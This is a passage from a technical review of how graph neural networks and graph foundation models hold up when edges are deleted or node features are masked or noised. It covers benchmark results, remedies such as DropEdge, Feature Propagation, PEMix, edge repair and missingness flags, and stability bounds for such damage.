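Guo and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests in their benchmark GRL-Safety. They trained twelve methods on clean graphs, froze the weights and deleted 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the edges. They removed both directions of an edge together, kept self-loops, and repeated each test with five training seeds. The random numbers for deletion depended only on the data split and the rate, so all five trained models were apparently tested on the same damaged graph. The reported spread therefore reflects differences in training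 but not in which edges were deleted.

The table gives averages over CiteSeer, PubMed, WikiCS and DBLP, an academic network, at the highest level of damage. Drops are in percentage points.

| Method | Type | Accuracy with half the edges deleted | Drop from deletion | Drop from feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | Embedding of edges alone | 50.2% | 9.6 | – |
| Node2vec | Embedding of edges alone | 49.6% | 9.8 | – |
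| GAT | GNN | 73.7% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| UniGraph2 | Foundation model | 68.9% | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| GIT | Foundation model | 71.1% | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| OFA | Foundation model | 64.0% | 5.9 | 12.0 |

Redundant neighbours may explain GAT's small drop, since nodes in DBLP and WikiCS have about 30 and 37 neighbours on average. Each node's features may also be enough to identify its class without any edges, because they are a 768-number embedding of its text. The twelve methods do not include an MLP, so the benchmark does not measure how much the edges contributed.

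The large drops for DeepWalk and Node2vec are harder to interpret. Both methods take random walks over the graph and learn a vector for each node from the nodes that appear near it on the walks. A logistic regression then predicts the node's class from its vector. This prediction does not use the edges, as Guo and colleagues point out when they exclude both methods from another test. Deleting edges after training would therefore not change DeepWalk's predictions if its vectors and the regression were kept fixed.

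A drop of nearly ten points means that new walks on the damaged graph must have produced new vectors, a step the protocol does not describe. If training started again from random vectors, the new coordinates would have no fixed relation to the old ones, and the old classifier would do little better than uniform guessing, which would score about 21 percent on average on these four datasets. DeepWalk scored 50 percent, so the classifier was probably new as well, which would make these two results a case of retraining on the damaged graph. They show that methods relying on edges alone perform worse when edges are missing, but they are not comparable with GAT's 1.5 points.

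### Mixed results for graph foundation models

Graph foundation models learn from many graphs before adapting to a new one. Their robustness varied in GRL-Safety. When edges were deleted, UniGraph2 lost about as much performance as GAT, while OFA, which adds a node for each class and predicts links to it, lost four times as much.

Four datasets are too few to rank models with similar results. The standard deviation of the drop across datasets was 1.7 points for UniGraph2 and 3.9 for OFA. The clean accuracies implied by UniGraph2's deletion and noise results also differ by 0.4 points, so its 0.1-point advantage over GAT is not meaningful.

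The training of these models was also only partly clean. Guo and colleagues pretrained them on nine graphs, including PubMed and WikiCS, two of the four test datasets. Pretraining randomly dropped 20 percent of edges and features for GIT and 10 percent for UniGraph2. Training with missing inputs did not make GIT more robust than GAT, which had only ordinary dropout.

The benchmark's feature test adds random noise, with a standard deviation up to twice that of each feature, and masks nothing.

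### Masking and deletion on Photo

Rao and colleagues tested six standard models on Photo, the Amazon product network, where a node has about 31 neighbours. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over ten training seeds, with each kind of damage applied at 50 percent.

| Model | Clean | Edges deleted | Features masked | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.7 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 89.7 |
| GAT | 92.2 | 91.2 | 81.4 | 92.2 |
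| GraphSAGE | 93.9 | 93.0 | 73.3 | 93.6 |
| APPNP | 92.2 | 91.7 | 65.0 | 91.8 |
| GIN | 92.6 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| MLP | 88.5 | 88.5 | 70.7 | 86.6 |

Noise did not lower the scores of GCN and GAT, but masking reduced them by 8.5 and 10.8 points, respectively, so a model that passes a noise test may still do badly when values are missing.

Deleting edges lowered the score of every GNN except GIN by a point or less. GraphSAGE kept 83 percent of the lead it had over the MLP on clean data and APPNP kept 86 percent, but GIN kept only 27 percent. GCN kept half, but its clean lead was only 1.2 points, so that share is very uncertain.

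Under masking, APPNP scored 5.7 points lower on this graph than an MLP that used no edges and had the same share of features missing. Masking damages the predictions that APPNP spreads along edges, which explains a large loss but not why APPNP did worse than the MLP. It may have done worse because its feature network never learned to classify nodes on its own.

The results for models that average over neighbours fit the calculation in the earlier four-neighbour example. The MINT sweep, which refitted parts of the model, also showed larger losses from masking than from deletion. GIN is the exception, losing 1.5 points under masking and 3.0 under deletion.

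### Why GIN might withstand masking

Rao and colleagues give two contradictory explanations. In the main text they credit GIN's "structure-independent aggregation", but in an appendix they write that the same aggregation "exploits structure maximally". The main-text explanation cannot be right, because GIN sums over neighbours and therefore depends on the edges. Deleting edges also reduced GIN's performance more than any other model's.

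Heavy use of the neighbourhood is consistent with the losses when edges are deleted. It may also help when features are masked, since 31 neighbours with half their feature values still carry a lot of information. But GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE receive the same neighbours and lost between 8.5 and 20.6 points.

The scale of the inputs is another possible explanation. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so GIN is trained on inputs of very different sizes. A model that averages is trained on a narrower range, and setting features to zero then pushes its inputs outside that range. GIN software also commonly includes normalisation layers, which could reduce the effect of a change in scale. Multiplying every feature by 0.5 without masking any would test this explanation. If APPNP's accuracy also fell to about 65 percent, the change in scale alone would be enough to account for its loss under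 masking.

GIN's advantage may not be general. Rao and colleagues report that all models lost accuracy at comparable rates on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed as the share of masked features rose. It is also unclear from the description of the Photo test whether the masking rate applies to single values or whole nodes, which can change the result considerably.

Another problem is that Rao and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for this test in a separate search "optimized for robustness." GIN's accuracy on clean data was 92.6 percent in this test, compared with 93.0 percent in their main comparison. If the search used damaged data to choose settings, the table shows how robust each architecture can be after tuning for this kind of damage, rather than after ordinary tuning on clean data.

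When Ferrini and colleagues tuned the version of their method that uses flags on the power-grid dataset, they mostly selected GIN layers. This is only weak support, because those models were trained on data with gaps.

### Deleting every edge from citation networks

Rao and colleagues deleted up to 100 percent of the edges in the three citation networks and reported relative losses. Applying these losses to the clean scores in their main comparison gives the approximate accuracies below, in percent. Each cell shows accuracy with no edges deleted, then half, then all.

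| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82 → 77 → 71 | 72 → 68 → 65 | 79 → 78 → 76 |
| APPNP | 83 → 78 → 72 | 72 → 70 → 68 | 80 → 78 → 76 |
| GIN | 78 → 68 → 43 | 64 → 53 → 32 | 78 → 70 → 54 |
| MLP, no edges needed | 60 | 61 | 73 |

GIN's results confirm that the weights stayed fixed. A GIN trained without edges is a network applied to each node's own features, so it should come close to the MLP's 61 percent on CiteSeer. The frozen GIN, whose weights were trained on sums over whole neighbourhoods, reached 32 percent.

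GCN and APPNP unexpectedly still beat the MLP on all three networks when every edge was deleted, by about 11 points or more on Cora. This is probably because there were only 20 labels per class. An MLP learns only from the features of the labelled papers, while a GCN also learns from the features of nearby papers, and deleting edges after training doesn't change its weights. The advantage should shrink when labels are plentiful, as on Photo, where 60 percent of the nodes were available for training.

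These losses are also larger than on Photo. With half the edges deleted, GCN lost about 5 points on Cora and 0.6 on Photo, which fits the difference in neighbours per node (roughly four on Cora and 31 on Photo). Liang and colleagues tested a frozen GCN with half the edges deleted, and its results were within about a point of these on both networks.

### A collapse between 50 and 70 percent

One study tested a new model, the Graph Hopfield Network. At each step, the model pulls a node's representation towards those of its neighbours and towards a set of learned patterns, called the memory. On the Photo dataset with half the features masked, the best version scored 91.9 percent, while a version without the memory scored 86.9 percent. With clean features, the version without the memory did as well as the others, so the memory seems to help mainly when features are missing.

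A longer sweep of another version shows how far this protection extends.

| Features masked | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 67.9 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

The model lost only 3 points with up to 50 percent of features masked, then almost 23 in the next step. The spread between runs also grew tenfold, so some trained models failed much more badly than others. Rao and colleagues checked whether the model relied more on its memory as features disappeared. A learned gate controls this reliance, and its average value barely moved, from 0.727 to 0.723, so the protection at moderate masking rates was not a response to the missing data.

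Many sweeps, including the deletion sweep in GRL-Safety, end at 50 percent. On this evidence, a flat curve up to 50 percent is a poor basis for predicting results at 70 percent.

### One labelled node per class

Liu, Ding and Xie (2026), in *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs*, tested foundation models under harder conditions, with only one labelled node per class in the target graph. Their model, R-GFM, samples neighbourhoods of several sizes around a node and links similar ones into a small second graph. They damaged the inputs only during evaluation, in steps of ten percentage points up to 50 percent.

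When Liu and colleagues deleted half the edges, R-GFM's accuracy fell from 52.7 to 46.9 percent, and the best competing model scored about 41.2. When they set the features of half the nodes to zero, R-GFM scored 46.8 percent and the best competitor 41.8. Masking and deletion lowered R-GFM's accuracy by almost the same amount, about 6 points, whereas the two drops differed for most models on Photo. The unit of masking in this test is clearly the whole node.

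The five-point lead is uncertain because results from one label per class depend heavily on which nodes are labelled. In the main comparison, R-GFM's standard deviation ranged from 3.3 points on one dataset to 12.1 on another. The description of the robustness test does not name its dataset, and the clean score of 52.7 matches none of the eight in the main comparison, so readers can't relate the losses to the number of neighbours or to homophily.

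### Heterophilous graphs

Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning*, trained seven models normally and removed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the edges only at test time. They used CiteSeer and Cornell, a small heterophilous network of web pages. With half of CiteSeer's edges removed, GCN fell from 58.9 to 57.0 percent and GAT from 60.8 to 59.5 percent, consistent with the small losses found elsewhere.

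On Cornell, five of the six standard models scored higher with half the edges deleted than with the full graph. APPNP, for example, rose from 22.1 to 28.1 percent. Removing edges to misleading neighbours could explain the gains, but the standard deviations were mostly around 10 points, and several models had barely learned the task. GraphSAGE scored 22.7 percent on Cornell before any deletion, whereas Rao and colleagues reached 76.2 percent with the same architecture, though perhaps on different splits. On CiteSeer, GIN scored 16.2 percent on clean data, no better than guessing among six classes, so the study cannot show whether deleting edges lowers GIN's accuracy.

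Yan and colleagues describe their proposed model, DSAL, as more stable than the others. On Cornell, it was the most accurate at every rate but also lost the most accuracy, falling from 54.1 to 46.7 percent. This could be because Cornell's edges contain useful information that the weaker models had never learned to use.

Rao and colleagues did not report a deletion test on heterophilous graphs, which would be valuable with better-trained models. On Cornell, they found that an MLP reached 73.0 percent and a GCN only 40.3, so deleting edges could improve a frozen GCN a lot if the neighbours are the problem.

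### Language models and graph transformers

Wang, Kharel and Gao (2025), in *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?*, compared GNNs with and without help from large language models on Cora. They removed edges, features, nodes or labels before training, so their results show what a model can still learn from damaged data. A GCN with ordinary text features scored 88.0 percent on clean data and 75.6 percent when averaged over the worst case for each kind of damage. With text embeddings from Mistral, its score fell less, from 87.9 to 81.7 percent.

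Methods that use a language model to write extra text or create extra nodes did less well. Two of them, TAPE and LLM4NG, averaged 77.2 and 78.3 percent in the worst cases. Better embeddings appear to help more than generated content, perhaps because they spread the same information over many numbers. It's unclear whether a frozen model would benefit equally. GRL-Safety kept the weights fixed, and LLaGA, which converts a node's neighbourhood into input for a language model, still lost accuracy when edges were deleted.

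Graph transformers, which use attention to connect distant nodes directly, might depend less on any single edge. Neither GRL-Safety nor the Photo test included any, and Rao and colleagues list the comparison as future work. Many of these models also use the edges to compute each node's position in the graph, so deleting edges could still affect them in ways that would not be expected from GNN results.

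### Repeated findings and single results

| Finding for frozen models | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting half the edges costs GCN or GAT about 0.5 to 5 points on citation and product networks | Guo and colleagues, Rao and colleagues, Yan and colleagues | Repeated in three studies |
| Robustness to damaged features does not predict robustness to deleted edges | Guo and colleagues with noise, Rao and colleagues with masking | Repeated in two studies |
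| GIN loses more than GCN and APPNP under deletion | Rao and colleagues | One study, four datasets |
| GCN and APPNP beat an MLP even with no edges left | Calculated from Rao and colleagues | One study, three datasets with few labels |
| GIN withstands masking, and APPNP falls below an MLP | Rao and colleagues | One dataset, masking unit unclear |
| Accuracy collapses between 50 and 70 percent masking | Rao and colleagues | One model on one dataset |
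| UniGraph2 loses little under deletion and OFA loses more | Guo and colleagues | One study, four datasets |
| R-GFM stays ahead of other models with one label per class | Liu and colleagues | One study, by the model's designers |
| Deletion slightly helps standard GNNs on a heterophilous graph | Yan and colleagues | One dataset, poorly trained models |
| DeepWalk and Node2vec lose nearly 10 points under deletion | Guo and colleagues | One study, probably not frozen |

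## Testing methods meant to reduce the damage

Engineers can try to limit these losses by training the model on damaged inputs, repairing inputs before the model receives them, or marking which input values are missing. Published tests often combine two of these methods, which makes it hard to know which one helped.

### Training with random deletions and masks

DropEdge deletes random edges while a model is learning. At every training step it draws a matrix $K^{(\ell)}$ for each layer $\ell$, whose entries are 0 with probability $q$ and 1 otherwise, and passes messages over

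$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = K^{(\ell)} \odot A + I$$

The identity matrix $I$ keeps every self-loop. Training draws new matrices after each weight update. After training, the model predicts on the full graph. DropEdge therefore simulates links that fail separately in each layer and each direction. To prepare a model for lasting failures, one would draw a single set of edges per step, remove each edge in both directions, and use the resulting graph in every layer.

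Feature-mask training likewise hides a new random set of feature values at each step, replaces them with the placeholder and updates the weights. It resembles dropout on the input, but ordinary dropout also divides the surviving values by $1-q$ to keep the average input the same size. Nothing makes that correction when a sensor fails, so training should use the placeholder used in deployment and leave the surviving values unscaled.

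DropEdge was introduced to address over-smoothing, the tendency of node representations in deep GNNs to become too similar, rather than missing inputs. Singh and colleagues tested it in GCNs and GATs with two to eight layers, at dropping probabilities from 0 to 0.9. They also tested DropNode, which sets whole node representations to zero and rescales the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between the dropping probability and accuracy on the full graph.

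| Method and model | Cora | CiteSeer | Chameleon | Squirrel | TwitchDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropEdge, GCN | +0.40 | +0.45 | −0.72 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| DropEdge, GAT | +0.55 | +0.55 | −0.24 | −0.64 | −0.39 |
| DropNode, GCN | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.86 | −0.79 | −0.47 |
| DropNode, GAT | −0.71 | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.29 | −0.51 |

As more edges were dropped, accuracy rose on the two homophilous graphs and fell on the three heterophilous ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that edge dropping harms tasks that need information from distant nodes, because it weakens those nodes' influence and the model fits local patterns instead. Training accuracy rose, which counts against too much regularisation as the cause, since that should have lowered both training and test accuracy.

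The choice of datasets is the weak point, because heterophily is only a proxy for dependence on distant nodes. A graph whose labels provably depend on nodes five edges away would be a more direct test. Still, the result is a good reason not to add DropEdge by default.

Every test used the full graph, so the results don't show whether DropEdge protects a model against edge deletion. Testing that would require two models, one trained with DropEdge and one without, each frozen and tested across the same series of deletions. The closest evidence so far comes from the foundation model GIT, which was pretrained with dropped edges but still lost more performance than GAT when edges were deleted. The two models differ in too many other ways to tell whether the training method helped or hurt.

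### Gaps that differ from the training gaps

A model trained on the same perturbation used in the test may have learned to handle only that perturbation. Ferrini and colleagues trained models on the power-grid dataset ELECTRIC with half the values missing, under three rules, and tested them on complete data. They ran the uniform case twice, so its column has two scores.

| Method (F1 on complete data) | Feature-dependent training gaps | Class-dependent training gaps | Uniform training gaps |
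|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Zeros and flags | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.63, 0.72 |
| FairAC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.65, 0.64 |
| GCNmf | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91, 0.90 |

The method with flags was the best of these four after training with class-dependent gaps and close to the worst after training with uniform gaps. A GNN with zeros scored 0.91 when trained on complete data, so training with uniform gaps lowered its score on complete data by about 0.18. One likely reason is that complete data was rare during training. ELECTRIC has five features, so with half the values missing at random, only one node in 32 had all five.

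Drawing a new masking rate at each training step, with zero among the possible rates, should reduce this drawback. Whatever masking rule is used in training, the tests should include complete data, at least one other masking rate and at least one other masking rule. A model trained with masked features should also be tested with deleted edges, because training that protects against one may not protect against the other.

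### Filling features in from neighbours

Feature Propagation, the method called FP in earlier sections, assumes that neighbours have similar features. For one feature $x$, it looks for the missing values that make the differences along edges as small as possible:

$$E(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_{(i,j)\in E} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

The known values stay fixed. Setting the derivative for a missing value $x_i$ to zero gives $\sum_{j \in N(i)} (x_i - x_j) = 0$, so $x_i$ must equal the average of its neighbours. Some neighbours may be missing too, so FP repeats the averaging until the values settle:

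$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } x_i \text{ is known} \\ \sum_u S_{iu}\, x_u^{(t)} & \text{if } x_i \text{ is missing} \end{cases}$$

For a plain average, $S_{iu}$ is $1/d_i$ when $u$ is one of the $d_i$ neighbours of $i$, and 0 otherwise. Other normalisations of the adjacency matrix give variants of the same update.

Chialà and colleagues use this update to show what FP cannot recover. Let $M$ be the nodes where the feature is missing and $O$ the nodes where it is known. Once the values have settled, $x_M = S_{MM}x_M + S_{MO}x_O$, and therefore

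$$\hat x_M = B x_O, \qquad B = (I - S_{MM})^{-1} S_{MO}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(B) \le |\partial_O M|$$

where $\partial_O M$ is the observed border, the known nodes with at least one missing neighbour. The proof is short. A known node away from the border has no edge into the gap, so its column in $S_{MO}$ contains only zeros, and multiplying by the inverse leaves those zeros in place. The inverse exists, in the case of plain averaging, as long as every missing node has some path to a known one.

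Suppose 100 stations stand in a line and half of them stop reporting ozone. If every second station fails, all 50 working stations border a gap. If stations 26 to 75 fail, only stations 25 and 76 border the gap, and FP fills it with a straight line between their two readings, which erases any pollution peak in the middle. The theorem does not imply that the error must be large, because the true values may lie near that line. It also covers only methods that treat each feature separately and linearly.

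In an experiment on the patient graph TADPOLE, Chialà and colleagues averaged the results of FP and two extensions, PCFI and FISF. The area under the F1 curve was 0.725 with connected gaps (Recursive Transmission) and 0.754 with uniform ones. They did no significance tests. The difference was larger at high rates of missing values. With 90 percent missing, mean F1 was 0.54 with connected gaps and 0.73 with uniform ones. At 99 percent the order reversed, with 0.40 for connected gaps and 0.24 for uniform ones.

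However, the bottleneck may not be the main cause. Filling gaps with the median does not use the graph, yet its area fell by 0.038, compared with 0.029 for the propagation methods. The area for GCNmf, which uses a statistical model of the features, fell by 0.044. Connected gaps also deprive the GNN itself of informative neighbours, whichever method fills them.

### PEMix

Chialà and colleagues propose PEMix as an alternative that uses a node's position in the graph and does not copy values along edges.

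1. Compute a position vector $p_i$ for each node from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix derived from the edges. Closely connected nodes tend to get similar positions.
2. Model the nodes as a mixture of groups, each with its own typical features and typical position.
3. For each node, calculate the probability of belonging to group $k$ from its position and whatever features remain:

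$$\gamma_{ik} \propto \pi_k\, \mathcal N(p_i;\, \text{group } k) \prod_{j\ \text{known}} \mathcal N(X_{ij};\, \mu_{kj}, \sigma^2_{kj})$$

4. Compute the expected output of the first GNN layer over the possible missing values, instead of choosing one value to fill in.
5. Train the mixture and the GNN together on the labels.

Here $\pi_k$ is the overall share of group $k$, and $\mathcal N$ is a normal density. If a node has lost every feature, the product is empty and the node's position alone determines its group. GCNmf works similarly but doesn't use positions, so it is the natural control.

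The table gives areas over all masking rates. Higher is better for TADPOLE, and lower is better for the two forecasting datasets, PEMS-BAY (road traffic) and Engrad, which are scored by mean absolute error.

| Method | TADPOLE, connected | TADPOLE, uniform | PEMS-BAY, connected | PEMS-BAY, uniform | Engrad, connected | Engrad, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 0.725 | 0.747 | 4.20 | 4.04 | 6.52 | 5.50 |
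| GCNmf | 0.715 | 0.759 | 3.92 | 3.39 | 7.37 | 6.06 |
| Zeros and flags | 0.747 | 0.748 | 4.19 | 3.91 | 7.58 | 5.84 |
| PEMix | 0.824 | 0.809 | 3.76 | 3.46 | 7.21 | 5.75 |

On Engrad, FP beat PEMix under both masks, including the connected one that PEMix was designed for. On a fourth dataset, all methods were within half a percent of each other.

On TADPOLE, PEMix scored 0.828 with complete features and 0.822 with 99 percent missing in connected gaps, which left only about 83 of 8,325 values. Nearly all the information must then have come from the edges, which are based on the patients' complete measurements. A hospital missing those measurements could not have built the graph. PEMix's smaller gain on PEMS-BAY is more convincing because a road network does not depend on the traffic readings.

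Chialà and colleagues also checked whether the positions alone explain the gain. A model that received only positions had an area of 0.292 on TADPOLE, and they conclude that the benefit comes from using positions to model the missing features. That result is hard to reconcile with the score at 99 percent missing, where PEMix also received little besides positions. The positions-only model may have trained badly. Appending the positions to features that FP had already filled in is a better comparison. It raised the area from 0.725 to 0.775, a gain about half as large as PEMix's advantage over FP.

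On three datasets with natural gaps, the errors of PEMix and GCNmf differed by about 1 percent or less. PEMix had lower error on air quality (18.73 against 18.91) and on the traffic dataset METR-LA (6.45 against 6.52), and slightly higher error on solar power (12.02 against 11.99).

### Repairing deleted edges

If links have disappeared, similar features can suggest replacements. Seddik and colleagues had proposed adding a matrix of feature similarities to the adjacency matrix. Goel and Kanniainen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, add only a few edges per node. For each node, their method finds the $k$ unconnected nodes with the most similar features and links them with a weight proportional to

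$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_{ij}^2}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the features. The scale $\sigma_i$ is the distance from node $i$ to one of its nearest nodes in feature space, so the weights adapt to how crowded that region is. The method also multiplies the weight of each surviving edge by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which is higher when the two ends have similar features and share neighbours.

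| GCN accuracy, percent | Cora, clean | Cora, 25% deleted | Cora, 50% deleted | CiteSeer, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 79.9 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 61.9 |
| Added edges only | 79.9 | 79.4 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Full repair | 80.5 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 66.4 |

The added edges account for nearly all the improvement. Full repair gained only 0.4 points on PubMed with half the edges deleted. Goel and Kanniainen chose the settings on clean validation data and kept them for every deletion rate, which is good practice.

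They trained each GCN on the same graph they tested it on, repaired or not, so they did not measure the gains on a frozen model. The GCN trained on the unrepaired graph lost 7.2 points on Cora with 50 percent of edges deleted. Rao and colleagues found that a frozen GCN lost only about 5 points at the same deletion rate. The two studies differ in other respects, but the comparison suggests that when labels are scarce, keeping the old weights may be better than retraining on a damaged graph.

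### Repair with the weights frozen

An operator whose sensors have just failed has a trained model but no time to retrain it. FP can run as a separate step before the model because it outputs an ordinary feature matrix. Edge repair can too, because a GNN accepts any graph. Klicpera and colleagues showed that such changes can help when they added propagation only at prediction time. But Chialà and colleagues trained their models on data with gaps, and Goel and Kanniainen trained theirs on repaired graphs, so neither study measures what an operator would gain without retraining.

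A test of this is cheap to run. Freeze a model trained on complete data, damage the input, repair it and calculate the share of the loss that the repair recovers:

$$\text{Recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 90 percent on clean data, 70 percent with missing values set to zero, 80 percent with column means and 83 percent with FP. FP recovers 65 percent of the loss, but column means recover 50 percent, so using the graph adds only three percentage points more than column means. For masked word lists, an even simpler repair to compare against is dividing the remaining values by the share left unmasked, which restores the average size of the input but not the lost words.

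The tester should also apply an edge repair to the undamaged graph. Added edges change the averages that the frozen weights were fitted to, so the repair might make predictions worse when nothing has failed, even if it helps after a failure. Randomized smoothing, another option at prediction time, combines predictions from many randomly damaged copies of the input.

### Telling the model what is missing

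Ferrini and colleagues use the name GNNmim for the method that fills missing features with zeros and joins them to the missingness mask, which serves as a set of flags. The flags never vary in complete data, so a model trained only on such data cannot learn to use them. Adding artificial masks during training solves this, but the proper comparison is then a model trained with the same masks and no flags.

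Ferrini and colleagues made that comparison on their synthetic graph. With uniform gaps, flags raised the F1 of zero filling by at most 0.04. With gaps concentrated in the informative columns, they raised it by 0.08 to 0.14 at rates from 20 to 90 percent. But in the same setting, flags lowered the score of FP by up to 0.12, perhaps because its filled values were already useful and the flags mostly added inputs to fit.

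Ferrini and colleagues also compared GNNmim with MICE, a standard statistical method that fills gaps by predicting each column from the others. On ELECTRIC with half the values missing under the class-dependent rule, a GNN with MICE scored 0.561 and GNNmim scored 0.850.

RelBench provides large relational databases with naturally missing values for testing the idea. The baseline is a GNN that fills in missing values with column means. Ferrini and colleagues added flags to this baseline, and Chialà and colleagues later added PEMix and more tasks. Where the two papers report different baseline scores, the table gives both.

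| Task | Measure | Means | Flags | PEMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event attendance | Error | 0.263 | 0.255 | – |
| Adverse events in clinical trials | Error | 43.5, 44.5 | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Success of trial sites | Error | 0.424, 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.391 |
| Author publications | Error | 0.503 | 0.505 | – |
| Racing driver's position | Error | 4.02 | 4.03 | 4.21 |
| Trial outcome | ROC-AUC | 0.686 | 0.679 | 0.706 |
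| Racing driver in top three | ROC-AUC | 0.755 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| Forum user engagement | ROC-AUC | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.907 |

Lower errors and higher ROC-AUC scores are better. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one. In the first paper, flags helped on every task except author publications, where only 0.07 percent of the values are missing. This pattern is weaker with the extra tasks included, because flags did not help to predict trial outcomes or drivers' positions, even though these tasks come from the same databases as tasks where flags did help. Each score is an average of three training runs, and the two baseline scores for trial sites differ by about half of the improvement first reported for flags. The training data also had missing values, so none of these models is frozen in the sense of this test.

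### A fair comparison

Five versions of the same GNN are enough to separate the effects of training, repair and flags.

| Version | Training input | Test input | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | Damaged | The loss without any remedy |
| B | Complete | Damaged, then repaired | B − A: repair of a frozen model |
| C | Randomly masked | Damaged | C − A: mask training |
| D | Randomly masked, with flags | Damaged, with flags | D − C: flags |
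| E | Randomly masked, then repaired | Damaged, then repaired | E − C: repair with retraining |

For deleted edges, the same design works with deletions in place of masks.

Every version should get the same number of tuning trials on the same validation data. Ferrini and colleagues searched over layer types for GNNmim and the simple filling methods, but kept the original architectures of GCNmf, GSPN, FairAC and GOODIE because those methods come with their own layers. That is understandable, but some of GNNmim's lead over those four may come from the wider search.

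Tests should also measure accuracy on complete data. A remedy that loses two points on complete data and gains ten during outages raises average accuracy only when outages take up more than a sixth of the time. The sweep should also include kinds of damage not used in training or tuning, such as connected gaps for a model trained with uniform masks.

A method can be too slow to use even if it scores well. On a synthetic graph with 50,000 nodes, Ferrini and colleagues measured run times of 5.0 seconds when zeros replaced the missing features, 6.3 with GNNmim, 28 with GCNmf and 150 with GSPN, while FairAC exceeded their 12-hour limit. For repairs made at prediction time, the delay after a failure matters more than training time. A direct search for similar nodes on PubMed compares 194 million pairs, and PEMix has to recompute its positions whenever the edges change.

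## Mathematical bounds and certificates for deletion and masking

A sweep tests only some of the possible removals, and an untested one could do more harm. Theorems can cover every removal of a given kind. A stability bound gives an upper limit on how much a removal can change the model's output. A certificate guarantees that a node's predicted class stays the same for every removal of up to $r$ edges or feature values. Neither guarantees that the class is correct.

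A large change in a node's scores can leave its predicted class unchanged if all the scores shift by about the same amount, and a small change can alter the class if the top two scores are close. If a node's scores change by at most $\eta$ in Euclidean length, the gap between any two of them changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\eta$. A stability bound therefore certifies that a node's predicted class will not change if its top two scores differ by more than $\sqrt2$ times the bound. In practice, the bounds are usually far too large to certify predictions this way.

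### Expected change when links fail at random

Gao and colleagues study networks whose layers apply polynomial filters, $\sum_k h_k S^k x$. Here $x$ is the input signal, $S$ is the adjacency matrix or the Laplacian, and each power of $S$ stands for one more exchange of messages. If each link fails with probability $p$, the expected squared change in the output $\Phi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\Phi-\Phi\|^2 \le C\,p\,\|x\|^2+O(p^2), \qquad C = n\,\alpha\, C_L^2\, L^2\, C_\sigma^{2L} F^{2L-2}$$

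for $n$ nodes, $L$ layers and $F$ features per layer. $C_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function, usually 1, and $C_L$ limits how quickly the filter's response can vary. The factor $\alpha$ is the largest number of neighbours if $S$ is the adjacency matrix and 2 if it is the Laplacian. The bound is linear in $p$ because a link that fails with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is close to $p$ when failures are rare.

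The theorem assumes that links fail independently and that failures are redrawn for every exchange, so it does not directly cover a graph that loses its edges once. The filters' responses must also change gradually and flatten out at large eigenvalues of $S$, which makes the filters worse at telling some signals apart. The $O(p^2)$ remainder has no stated size, so the theorem gives no usable bound at a deletion rate of 50 percent. The simulations covered losses of 1 to 6 percent.

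The constant $n L^2 F^{2L-2}$ is large even for small networks. It is 409,600 for one simulated network with 100 nodes, two layers and 32 features. At a loss rate of 3 percent, the first term of the bound is about 12,300 times $\alpha C_L^2\|x\|^2$, yet the network lost little accuracy. The bound also grows with every added layer, whereas the measured loss of accuracy fell from one layer to two and then rose.

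### Bounds that depend on the edges and the features

The constant $C$ does not depend on which links fail. Testa, Battiloro and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a bound for a single layer that sums one term per edge, weighted by that edge's probability of changing. In graphs with dense clusters, the terms are largest for edges between clusters. The formula estimates the new eigenvalues and eigenvectors from the clean graph, so it is approximate and holds only when few edges change. In one test, accuracy fell quickly when edges between clusters changed and hardly at all when edges inside clusters changed. The labels in that test depended on the number of edges between clusters, which nearly guaranteed this result.

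Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, bring in the features. They fix the changed edges and average over random inputs, whereas Gao and colleagues fix the input and average over random edges. Let $K=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ hold the average products of the feature values at each pair of nodes, and let $E$ be the clean filter minus the damaged one. For a single linear filter, the expected change is exactly

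$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ex\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(E K E^\top)$$

Suppose the filter is a plain sum over neighbours, and each node's value has mean 0 and variance 1. A tester deletes the edges joining node $u$ to $v$ and $v'$, whose values have correlation $\rho$. The sum at $u$ loses $x_v+x_{v'}$, which has an expected square of $2+2\rho$. The sums at $v$ and $v'$ each lose $x_u$, which has an expected square of 1. The total expected squared change in the output is therefore $4+2\rho$, compared with 4 for two edges that share no node. Where neighbours have similar features, deletions around one node therefore change the output more than the same number of scattered deletions.

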